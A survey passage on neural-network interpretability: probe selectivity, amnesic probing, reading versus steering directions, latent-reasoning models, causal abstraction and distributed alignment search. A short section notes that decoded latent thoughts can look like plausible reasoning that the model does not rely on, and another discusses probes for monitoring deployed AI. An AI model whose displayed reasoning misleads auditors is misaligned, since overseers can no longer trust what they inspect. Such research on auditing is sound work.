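Early critics of probing had a more basic doubt, which was whether high accuracy reflects the vector at all. Given enough training data, a flexible probe can learn a task from almost any vectors that still identify the words in a text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For the task of predicting a word's part of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

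selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The vectors came from ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags but 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. Cutting the first probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags.

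Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from easier access to the identity of each word.

Later work disputed the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a control task gives each word a single fixed answer, whereas a real word such as "run" can be a noun or a verb, so the control may be relatively trivial and unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, so selectivity does not measure only the probe's capacity to memorise.

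Barez and colleagues still describe selectivity as a check on whether a vector encodes a property. But even a perfectly selective probe does not show whether the network uses that property.

### Amnesic probing

To test whether BERT uses a property that can be decoded from its final vectors, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the decodable information. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated both steps on what was left until no probe did better than guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words from the altered vectors. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

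BERT could see the words it was predicting in this test, and it got 94% of them right before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
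| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected where phrases start and end much better than chance, yet removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it far more than the random control did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with importance to word prediction (about 0.09), although six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

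The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker than the fall in accuracy to 7.1% suggests. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, so deleting 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them, and deleting random directions did almost as much damage. With the words to be predicted hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of deletion.

There can also be more than one explanation when removing a concept does no damage. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. When the words were hidden, removing the boundaries from the final vectors lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, so BERT may still make slight use of them there. The method also deletes only what linear probes can find, so a later non-linear layer could use what remains.

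### Reading directions and steering directions

A small example shows why the best direction for predicting a concept need not be the best for changing the output. Suppose a latent vector has two coordinates, x1 and x2, and that inputs with and without the concept form two clouds of the same shape. Within each cloud, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8:

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

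The centres of the clouds differ by δ = (1, 0). On average, x1 is higher by 1 when the concept is present, while x2 is the same either way. If the clouds follow normal distributions, the most accurate linear probe has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹δ.

The determinant of Σ is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so Σ⁻¹ = [[2.78, −2.22], [−2.22, 2.78]] and w = (2.78, −2.22). The probe gives x2 a large negative weight even though the two classes do not differ on x2.

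The weight is useful because x2 shares much of its random variation with x1. Since w is proportional to (1, −0.8), the probe in effect computes x1 − 0.8·x2, which cancels most of the shared variation. The gap between the class means is still 1, but the standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to 0.6. If the classes are equally common, accuracy rises from 69% with x1 alone to 80%.

Suppose the later layers use only x1. A push of length 1 along δ raises x1 by 1. A push of the same length along w raises x1 by 0.78 and lowers x2 by 0.62, so it has less of the intended effect and also changes a coordinate unrelated to the concept.

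The mean difference δ is not always the best steering direction, because that depends on what the rest of the network computes. If the later layers computed x1 − 0.8·x2, for example, the most efficient push would be along w. The best reading direction depends instead on how the data vary. The probe and the mean difference point the same way whenever the mean difference lies along one of the clouds' principal axes. If the centres had differed by (1, 1), for instance, the probe would have been (0.56, 0.56).

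The example also helps explain why amnesic probing deletes so many directions. After researchers delete w, the centres still differ along the remaining direction, and a second probe is right 59% of the time. Deleting δ instead would have left nothing for a linear probe to detect. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reproduced the overall pattern of Elazar and colleagues' results and proposed two more precise ways to remove a property, one of them based on class means.

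### A comparison at equal disturbance

In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the probe and the mean difference. Each direction comes from the formula

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe that fully corrects for correlated variation, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, λ = 1 gives the direction (1, −0.4) and λ = 10 gives (1, −0.07). To compare models, they expressed λ in units of τ, the average variance per coordinate.

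They used three language models from different families and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random text with the concept a higher score than a random text without it. For steering, they measured how far a push moved the model towards the true answer over the best false one, or towards positive words over negative ones. A stronger push increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared all directions at strengths that caused the same average change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences.

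Probing worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best at λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. Across ten depths in each model, the best steering direction matched the best probe or lay closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 cases.

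How much a poorly chosen direction weakened steering depended on the concept. For truthfulness, pushing along the best probe had 21–64% of the effect of pushing along the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two did 27–56% better. That gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the same texts were used for the probe and as steering prompts.

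Sadeghi and Becker roughly predicted where steering would peak by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour. This assumption led them to underestimate some of the effects, so other parts of the push must sometimes matter. They also measured side effects only on neutral text, and two pushes that disturb neutral text equally may disturb the task by different amounts.

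### Four probes and an average

Probe directions can sometimes steer well, as *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found in a study of conflicting instructions. For example, a developer's system prompt might ask for a data format while the user asks for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts. Just before the model answered, a probe could predict which instruction it would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, which gives the two outcomes equal weight. A classifier that knew only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 80%, so the vector added 17 percentage points.

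On four of the conflicts, steering with the direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance with the system prompt only from 13.2% to 15.6%, and it caused refusals and repetition. The team also trained one probe per conflict, and steering with the average of the four directions raised compliance to 53.0%. At a somewhat lower strength, compliance was 39.5% with the average and 11–26% with the individual probes. Averaging may have cancelled what was specific to each conflict and kept what they had in common. However, steering had no effect in two of the eight test conditions, and the steering results cover only one model.

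This team discarded broken text before counting. One direction had seemed to raise compliance to 27.6%, but 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops.

### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's direction may combine parts that the network uses with parts that it ignores. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues looked for both kinds of part in a probe for truth (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026). They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge whether factual statements were true or false, and told it to answer deceptively. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements.

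The team then used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features to divide up the effect. They ranked the features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to the feature. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equal numbers of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The 27% was the most favourable result. Averaged over five resamplings of the data, with 23 features removed, the figures were 10.5% for features high on both lists, 5.9% for those high only on probe alignment, and 1.0% for random features. On statements that the team had not used for the rankings,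 they were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%.

The shared features had an advantage because the team had selected them partly for their estimated influence on the output. But that estimate was not enough on its own, since removing the 16 most sensitive features changed only 5.4% of answers.

Alignment is a poor guide partly because a feature can point in almost the same direction as the probe and still contribute nothing if it is never active. When the team instead chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on both alignment and activity, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the entire direction. The probe was therefore quite a good guide to what the model used, as long as the team took activity into account.

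Removing the features made the model less likely to answer "True", whether or not that was correct. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment therefore does not show that the features represent deception. The results also come from one layer of one model.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Even a good steering direction does not work equally well on every input. In October 2026, Shafran and Geva, in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derived a formula for why. They measured a concept's expression as the total probability that the model gives to tokens associated with it. For a small push v, the change in this probability is approximately

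σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv).

Here Jv lists how much the push changes the score of every token in the vocabulary, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation Corr weight each token by its current probability.

The first factor is *capacity*, which measures how strongly the push affects the output in any way. The second is *responsiveness*. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of q, responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is one half and about 0.03 when q is one in a thousand. A small push therefore has little effect on q when q is near 0 or 1. The third factor is *alignment*, which measures whether the push raises the scores of the concept's tokens specifically. When alignment is negative, the push suppresses the concept.

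In one example, Shafran and Geva told a model that box A is blue and box B is green, then asked for the colour of box A. They pushed the vector towards "green" at different words. The output was most sensitive to pushes at the final word, but alignment was only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The estimated effect of pushing at "green" was 3.2 times as large as at the final word.

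They then measured capacity, responsiveness and alignment for 50 concepts in four language models, using 16,000 passages of ordinary text. Compared with cases where all three were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it.

The best direction for a concept also changed with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two passages had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from one passage kept only 10–40% of its alignment in another, and less in early layers. A direction that the network uses for a concept in one passage may therefore have little effect in another, so a single failed attempt to change the output by pushing along a direction is weak evidence that the network never uses the concept.

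By one measure, the output's sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 of the latent space's several thousand directions. Shafran and Geva used this finding to build "causal probes", which they trained as usual but restricted to the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. In the two-coordinate example, this would be like letting the probe use only x1.

Causal probes steered 17% better than ordinary probes in Llama and 118% better in Gemma, with the other two models in between. Their median detection accuracy was only slightly lower, at 90.4% compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. Ordinary probes evidently put weight on directions that slightly improved prediction but hardly helped steering. In many cases, though, causal probes steered only about as well as the simple mean difference. Their main advantage is that the same direction works for both detection and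 steering.

### When decoding and control coincide

A direction that separates texts by language does seem to control the network's output. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) collected latent vectors from two small language models for 20,000 pairs of translated sentences. For each layer, he found the 150 directions along which the vectors vary most (the principal components) and chose the one that best separated the two languages.

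Pushing along this direction in layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B made the model answer English prompts in Chinese, with Chinese characters making up 99.4% of the text. Random pushes of the same length gave 2.7%. Steering the other way cut the share of Chinese characters in answers to Chinese prompts to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for random pushes. Switching between English and Spanish also worked, so the direction doesn't merely control which script the model writes in.

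The direction that can be used to decode the language only partly controls it. Removing the direction in early or middle layers left the share of Chinese unchanged at 89%. Removing it in the last layer reduced the share to 17.6%, and the model mostly switched to English. Pushing along the direction can change the language, but the model can also keep to a language without it in early or middle layers, presumably because other directions carry the same information.

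Srivastav did not compare the direction with a trained probe or with the mean difference, so it may not be the best direction for either task. It may have succeeded partly because he chose it from the principal components. In the two-coordinate example, the probe and the mean difference point in the same direction when the classes differ along a principal axis. Language may be a large enough source of variation that its classes differ nearly along one.

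### Models that reason in latent vectors

Many language models write out intermediate steps in words before they answer. Latent reasoning models instead feed a latent vector back in as the next input, repeating this several times before answering. Researchers call these vectors latent thoughts. These models leave no written steps to inspect, so anyone who wants to follow the reasoning has to decode the vectors.

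Earlier studies had found patterns that looked like reasoning in two such models. Coconut's training gradually replaces written steps with latent thoughts. On puzzles that require following links through a graph, its thoughts seemed to represent several possible paths at first and then only the right one. CODI learns to compress written reasoning into latent thoughts. On arithmetic problems, applying the logit lens to those thoughts revealed intermediate results, as if the model were using those thoughts as a scratchpad.

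In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (June 2026), Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues tested whether these patterns came from latent reasoning and whether they drove the answers. They trained versions of GPT-2 small, an early language model, along with several controls. The most important control, pause-as-thought, followed Coconut's training programme but used fixed, learned tokens instead of the fed-back vectors.

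The control reproduced both patterns. It showed the same apparent search through the graph as Coconut, and its thoughts contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's. A version of Coconut with a shuffled training programme still fed its vectors back, but its search pattern was reversed, with the right candidates fading at greater depth. The patterns therefore depended more on the training programme than on the feedback that supposedly produced them.

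The team then removed the thoughts and let the models answer immediately.

| Model | Graph puzzles, with thoughts | Without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, shuffled training | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut did just as well on the graph puzzles without the thoughts that researchers had interpreted as a search. On arithmetic, it lost most of its accuracy without its thoughts, so they mattered there. The shuffled version of Coconut got better at arithmetic without its thoughts, so removing thoughts can change how a model works as well as delete information.

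A model that can work without its thoughts may still be influenced by them when they are present. The team tested this by replacing the thoughts in one run with those from another, a kind of interchange intervention. This had almost no effect on graph puzzles. On arithmetic, however, restoring the thoughts from the original problem recovered much of the original output in Coconut and CODI, even when the rest of the input came from a different problem.

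Next, the team amplified only the directions in each thought to which the model's prediction error was most sensitive. Strong amplification changed Coconut's graph answers more often than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree. This fits the arithmetic results well, but the graph result needs more caution because they multiplied some components by up to 100, which could push the vectors far outside their normal range. An effect at that strength shows that the thoughts can affect an answer, but they may not normally do so.

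On the graph puzzles, Coconut's thoughts also barely changed from one step to the next. Copying the previous thought predicted the next one about as well as any formula the team fitted. On arithmetic, where the thoughts had more influence, they changed much more between steps.

These experiments used small models with only six latent thoughts per answer, so larger models may depend more on their latent thoughts. An auditor who decoded Coconut's latent thoughts on a graph puzzle would see plausible steps leading to the right answer, but the model would give nearly the same answers without those thoughts.

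## What would show that a vector carries a causal variable of the network?

If changing a vector changes the output, the network is sensitive to that vector, but this doesn't show what the vector contributes. Suppose a network adds numbers, and changing one of its vectors changes the answer. The vector might hold a partial sum or one of the numbers, or the change might just have disrupted the calculation. To show that the vector holds a particular quantity, researchers have to state what role the quantity plays in the computation and check that changing the vector affects the network's behavior as that role implies. Causal abstraction is the most developed framework for this.

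### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might first compute S = x + y and then add z. To test whether the network does the same, researchers start by proposing that a particular location in it, such as a group of neurons in one layer, holds S.

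The test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, but replace the values at the chosen location with those from a run on another input, the source. The remaining layers then compute the network's answer. Researchers make the same replacement in the algorithm, where they can work out the result by hand, and compare the two answers.

Let the base be 1 + 2 + 4 and the source 3 + 5 + 1. The ordinary answers are 7 and 9. In the source run S is 8, so putting it into the base run should give 8 + 4 = 12. Neither input gives 12 by itself, which makes this a much more specific prediction than "the answer will change". Other hypotheses about the location predict other answers:

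| What the location holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 12 |
| x and y, stored separately | 12 |
| only x | 9 |
| only y | 10 |
| only z | 4 |
| the finished total | 9 |
| nothing that later layers use | 7 |

Two of the hypotheses predict 9, but only because 3 + 2 + 4 happens to equal 3 + 5 + 1, and a different pair of inputs would separate them. The first two rows agree for every pair of inputs, so researchers have to look inside the location to tell them apart. If it stores x and y separately, swapping only the part that stores x will give 9. If it stores only the sum, swapping part of it can't replace x alone, because a sum of 8 could have come from 3 + 5 or from 2 + 6.

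With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network and the algorithm give the same output for every pair, and also pass a similar test for the location that holds z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The algorithm leaves out most of the network's detail but still predicts the effects of interventions.

### Scoring an imperfect match

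Few real networks match a simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. A network can do its task perfectly and still score below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that correctly reports whether two inputs are both true for all four possible input pairs, but matches the proposed algorithm's prediction on only 26 of 32 swaps, or 81.25%.

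A higher score does not always mean a better explanation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt three conditions for part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Suppose the adding network stores 8 when it reads 3 + 4, and so answers 9 to 3 + 4 + 1. It seems natural to say that it has misrepresented the sum. An algorithm with a special rule for 3 + 4 would fit the network better, but under that algorithm the network would have made no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm, without the special rule, may still explain more, and that preferring simple algorithms may lead to better predictions.

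### Distributed alignment search

Early tests matched each variable to its own group of neurons, and so missed variables that lie along directions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a two-neuron example. The inputs x1 and x2 are 1 for true and 0 for false, and the neurons hold

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
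h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2.

The output is "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the base's first input with the source's gives (1, 1), so the output should become true. But copying h1 from the source gives h1 + h2 = 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays false.

The network does store the two inputs separately, along directions rotated 20 degrees from the neuron axes. The combination 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 equals x1. Swapping the value along that direction turns the base vector into the vector for (1, 1), and the output becomes true.

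Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such directions by training. Researchers choose a layer and the number of directions to look for. If the columns of a table Q are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, then the swap is

h_new = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base).

Multiplying by QQᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen subspace. The algorithm supplies the right answer for each pair of inputs. Training adjusts Q, with the network's weights fixed, until the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's.

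Geiger and Wu's team first tried DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). In the first of three layers, DAS found subspaces for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with 100% accuracy. The best match with groups of neurons reached 73%, where guessing would give 50%. By the third layer, DAS did no better than guessing, presumably because the network had already combined the two results. The team then searched the subspace for the first pair and found no part that held the identity of the first object, so the network had kept only the relation between the objects.

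The second experiment came out differently. BERT classified whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS again found a perfect match, this time for a variable recording whether the first word implies the second. But a search inside the subspace split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. As in the second row of the adding table, the location held information about each word, from which a later step could compute the relation. The first score alone would have led the team to report a variable that this layer does not contain.

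These scores came from DAS's training data, so some of the fit may be luck. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares numbers, a search trained on 16 examples scored 100% on those examples but 68.8% on new ones. The study used 128 examples instead.

The size of the subspace matters too. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carried 1 in four-digit addition, using a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to include. Although a carry is a single yes-or-no fact, the subspace took up just over half of a vector with 4,096 coordinates in both versions of the model. Even a perfect swap of half the vector would not show where in that half the carry is, or what else was swapped with it.

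### RAVEL: changing one attribute and keeping the rest

RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests for unwanted changes of this kind. It uses things with several known attributes, such as Paris, which has a country, a continent and a language. Suppose researchers think they have found the subspace for a city's country. They replace its value in a run about Paris with its value from a run about Tokyo. The model's output should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

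Like the causal editing test of sparse autoencoders described earlier, RAVEL averages success at the two requirements. Swapping the whole vector would change the country every time but also change the language, so it scores about 50%, the same as changing nothing. In the original comparison on the language model Llama 2 7B, a version of DAS trained on both requirements at once scored highest.

A good RAVEL score rules out side effects only on the attributes that the benchmark checks. The benchmark also treats attributes as independent when there may be good reason for a model to connect them. If an intervention makes a model place Paris in Japan, the model's answer about the language spoken there might reasonably change too.

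### Patching through a dormant pathway

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Neel Nanda and colleagues pointed out that a swap can have exactly the predicted effect by a route that the network never normally uses. A network with three neurons is enough to show how. It takes in a number x and outputs the same number:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, output = 2·h2 + h3.

Only h3 carries x to the output. The neuron h1 has no connection to the output, and h2 is connected but dormant, since it is 0 for every input.

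Let x be 1 in the base and 5 in the source. Swapping h1, h2 or both leaves the output at 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between them, (h1 + h2)/√2, changes the output. The two runs differ by 4 in h1, and the swap spreads this difference over both neurons, adding 2 to each. The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had replaced x itself. DAS would give this direction a perfect score, although neither neuron contributes to the output when the network runs normally.

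Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses parts of the vector that don't affect the output, according to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Atticus Geiger, who led much of the work on causal abstraction, was an author of both the critique and the reply. The three-neuron network supports this view. The direction halfway between h1 and h3 includes the disconnected neuron, h1. A swap along it adds 4 to both neurons and gives an output of 5, but the change reaches the output through h3, as x normally does.

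The presence of h1 therefore doesn't distinguish the good direction from the bad one, but the resulting vectors do. The good swap produces (5, 0, 5), the network's ordinary vector for x = 5. The bad swap produces (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce. Checking whether swapped vectors resemble ordinary ones is a useful safeguard, but it can't settle every case. An interchange intervention mixes two runs, so in a large network even a legitimate swap may create a combination that has never occurred.

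### Any algorithm, any network

DAS looks only for straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. A network might store a variable in some curved arrangement, and a more flexible map from vectors to variables could find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task, so a match would not show which algorithm the network uses. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different latent vectors, and that for each possible output, every layer has some vector that leads to it.

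To see why, suppose the adding network has memorised all 1,000 answers and never computes x + y. Each input still has its own vector, so a complicated enough map can translate each vector into a code (S, x, z), where S = x + y. The base, 1 + 2 + 4, becomes (3, 1, 4), and the source, 3 + 5 + 1, becomes (8, 3, 1). Swapping S into the base gives (8, 1, 4), which the map can translate back into the latent vector for 1 + 7 + 4. The network then looks up the answer, 12, and passes the test. Passing would suggest that the network computes S, but only the map does.

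The proof shows that such a map exists but doesn't show that training can find it. Sutter and Minder's team therefore tried to train one on a task where a language model has to work out who receives something. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

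With flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly matched Pythia language models with random weights, even though those models cannot do the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage of training, but the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability and approached 100% only at the end of training.

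Random networks can thus yield features with accurate labels and also pass an intervention test. The intervention succeeds because of what the researchers' tool has learned.

### Which restrictions repair the test?

The obvious repair is to allow only linear maps. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued long ago that if any mapping counts, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed. In favour of linear maps, they cite the wide range of tasks in which researchers have found variables stored linearly, and the idea that later layers can easily read information stored this way. They knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable stored non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do store sequences that way.

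This is evidence about the variables researchers have found so far, mostly with linear tools. Sutter, Minder and colleagues regard the choice between linear and flexible maps as a dilemma, because linear maps may miss real variables, while flexible ones may appear to find variables the network doesn't have, and there is no agreed way to balance the two risks. They recommend linear maps where researchers have some reason to expect that the network stores the variable linearly.

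A linear map can also make a network seem to have a variable that it doesn't have. *Parasite Features* gives the example of a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. In one layer, the value of a neuron depends on whether the subject is male or female, but nothing later in the network uses it. This neuron, g, is −2 for "the man" and +2 for "the woman". A second coordinate in the same layer, n, is −1 for a singular verb and +1 for a plural one. "The man next to the counter" then has (g, n) = (−2, −1), and "the woman next to the counter" has (2, −1). Replacing the man's component along the direction halfway between g and n with the woman's adds 2 to each of his coordinates, giving (0, 1). The model now continues "The man next to the counter" with "are", so it seems to have a rule that women take plural verbs.

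Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Unlike the dormant neuron, n is active in ordinary use, so looking for unused pathways would not find it. They report that DAS, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, found parasite features in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

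Simple checks catch some of these cases. In the invented example, the supposed rule calls for "are" after a swap between two sentences about women. The swap changes nothing and the model still writes "is", so its ordinary behaviour already contradicts the rule. Checking that the network can do the task would also have excluded the random Pythia models, but not the network that memorised its sums.

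Testing on new kinds of input is more demanding. Sutter and Minder's team trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names. It was accurate on new sentences with those names but much less accurate when the names were new too, so an ordinary split into training and test data is not enough.

Running the search on a random network shows how well it can do when the network has learned nothing. Geiger and Wu's team did this in 2023 for the equality task. In small random networks DAS could not beat guessing, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. So a linear search can also find something to exploit in a random network if the hidden layer is large enough. This is another reason to prefer small subspaces and to be cautious about one that fills half of the vector.

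None of these checks proves that a variable is real, but each rules out one way of passing the test without one. The evidence is strongest when a small subspace, found with a linear map, passes on unfamiliar inputs, leaves other attributes unchanged and has no equivalent in a random network.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues place interchange interventions within the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three rungs correspond to three kinds of question: whether two things are associated, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a particular outcome would have been different if something else had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

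Suppose a linear probe predicts the sentiment of new reviews from a model's layer-12 vectors with 92% accuracy. This association shows that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that the model represents sentiment there.

Suppose researchers add the probe's direction to the vector, and the reviews the model writes become more favourable. This intervention shows that changing the vector in this way changes the output on the prompts they tested. It doesn't show that this is the only way sentiment affects the output, or that the same change will work in other contexts, where its effect can be quite different.

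A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as whether a model that judged a particular review positive would have judged it negative if its sentiment variable had taken the opposite value. Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the background conditions from what happened, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that swapping activations carries out only the second step, because it lacks a model of which variables exist and what should stay fixed.

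Researchers can run a network on the same review twice, changing only one vector, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. The second run shows how changing that vector affects the output. To measure the effect of sentiment, researchers also need to know that the vector represents sentiment and nothing else. If it also carries some information about topic, the second run changes the topic too, and the result can't be attributed to sentiment alone.

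Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to common methods by comparing what researchers often say with what the evidence supports:

| Method | Common claim | What the evidence supports | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model encodes the concept | The concept is decodable from the vector | Association |
| Sparse autoencoder | The features are the model's own concepts | The features rebuild the vectors sparsely | Association |
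| Automatic label | The feature stands for the named concept | The label predicts when the feature is active | Association |
| Removing or swapping components | These components are the mechanism | Changing them changes the output on the tested prompts | Intervention |
| Steering | The model has a variable for the concept | Adding the direction shifts the output | Intervention |

They also place DAS on the intervention rung. DAS tests a more specific prediction than steering does, but it measures agreement over many pairs of inputs and does not explain any single output.

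The team examined 186 claims in 50 papers to find out how often claims exceed the evidence. Of the claims they could score, 53.5% were worded in a way that allowed a stronger causal reading than the method justified. Most of these were one rung too high. Typically, the paper described a result from swapping activations as "the circuit" for a task, which implies that there could be no other.

The figure depends on how one reads certain words. The study put "encodes" and "represents" on the top rung, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from". Under the three conditions that Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt, a claim that a vector represents something would need evidence that the vector carries information about it, that the network uses this information, and that the vector can misrepresent it. Interventions can largely supply that evidence. When the team read conventional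 phrases charitably, the share fell to 47%. Language models did the scoring and agreed with one another only moderately. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers might take the wording, and that the findings behind it may be sound.

### Is it enough for a method to work?

Some researchers think that questions about true variables matter less than whether a method is useful. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for this pragmatic view in 2025. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should start from an ultimate goal, choose measurable tasks on which success would mean progress towards it, and judge a method by its results on those tasks. The argument is persuasive because the internal measures they might use instead, such as reconstruction error, sparsity and label scores, provide little evidence about what a model has learned.

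On this view, a company that wants to detect angry messages from customers should use a sentiment probe if it works better than the alternatives, whether or not the model itself uses the probe's direction. The company can also say that the probe works without overclaiming. One of the papers that Joshi and colleagues hold up as an example of careful wording is about probes for monitoring a deployed AI system, and it describes how well the probes perform without saying what the model represents.

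Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. They argue that this will happen only if the test has ruled out other explanations that would do equally well on the task but fail beyond it. They cite probes that were built on sparse autoencoder features and failed when the data changed. In their view, researchers need to know how far the evidence determines what a method has found (its identifiability) in order to know which assumption to check and what kind of failure to expect. They accept that practical success may be enough for exploratory work, but not where safety depends on the result. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown their approach predicts such failures in advance.

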